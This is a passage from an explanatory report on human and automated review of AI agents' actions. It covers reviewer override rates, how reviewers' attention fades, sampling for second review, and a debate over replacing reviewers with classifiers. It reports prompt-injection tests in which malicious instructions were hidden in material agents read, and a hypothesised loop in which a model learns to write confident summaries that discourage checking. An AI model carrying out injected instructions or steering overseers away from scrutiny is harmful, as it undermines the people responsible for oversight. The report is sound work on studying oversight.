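A plausible override rate does not show that the reviewer chose the right cases. In the example, about 40 of the 49 blocks are mistaken, so a reviewer who confirms all 49 is clearly not checking. But a reviewer who releases 40 could have released all 9 harmful actions and 31 harmless ones.

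Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking how reviewers' behavior changes over time. Reviewers' attention may be fading if they decide faster while approving at the same rate, or if they stop asking for more information in risky cases. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know about a measure may also learn to satisfy it, for instance by leaving a request open for longer before approving it.

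In a second reading, another person decides the same case without seeing the original answer, and someone investigates any disagreement. This can find mistakes that an override rate doesn't show. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to document how they choose a sample, how large it is, and what accuracy they expect.

The choice of sample strongly affects how many harmful actions a second review finds. In the example, a random sample of 100 from all the actions that went ahead would usually contain no harmful ones. But the reviewer released about 41 blocked actions, 4 of them harmful, and a second person could reread all 41 in less than half an hour. That would miss the harmful action that the classifier had allowed, so the company would still need an occasional wider sample.

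Defects found after review also help measure how well reviewers catch errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how serious each defect is and whether people find it during review, after review or only once the software is in use. If reviewers found 30 defects and users later found 20, the reviewers caught at most 60 per cent of the defects, since some may remain hidden.

### Replacing reviewers or helping them

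Companies disagree with some researchers about what to do when reviewers perform badly. Anthropic moved most routine approvals to a classifier, and its experiment supports that choice for clearly dangerous commands.

Evidence for automated review also comes from outside coding commands. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19.0 per cent of the attacks with unrestricted access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but auto mode could have prevented few of them, because only 0.09 per cent had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without safeguards.

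*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, criticises commercial products for offering AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, even though users cannot always control that review. The survey favours permissions that are easy to set and enforced by ordinary, predictable software.

Mitchell and colleagues object that companies have not given human reviewers a fair chance. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to people who rely on agents. These people must also do their own task while checking plans and commands that arrive faster than they can read them.

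If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and a developer trains an agent's model on those approvals, the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not one they have observed.

Their evidence for fading skills comes largely from other uses of AI, earlier work on automation and people's own reports. It makes the decline plausible but does not show how quickly someone who supervises agents would lose skill.

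They propose changes to both the software and the job:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent presents related changes together, and software handles checks that need no judgement.
- Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The reviewer is someone who does not benefit from an approval, and managers do not set targets that reward speed.

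Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act. Another is that better explanations will be enough. They agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and that a tired reviewer may not read it. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current laws still require oversight.

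Of the proposed changes, better information and feedback look more promising than breaks. Breaks alone would not have solved the problem in Anthropic's experiment, where testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Better information had a larger effect in the approval-screen study, and feedback may have helped the programmers who reviewed finished code. But none of these experiments compared a classifier with trained people using an improved screen on the same commands, so we don't know how much of the gap between them such changes could close.

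The two positions overlap in practice. Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks to handle routine matters, and Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes. They differ on how much a company should invest in its reviewers. Green goes further and would require a public agency to prove that its overseers can do the job before adopting an algorithm.

Automating review also makes it harder for human reviewers to stay skilled. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so the user gets a difficult case after a long period without practice. Regular work without the agent would help preserve the user's skill, but it would take up some of the time saved by automation.
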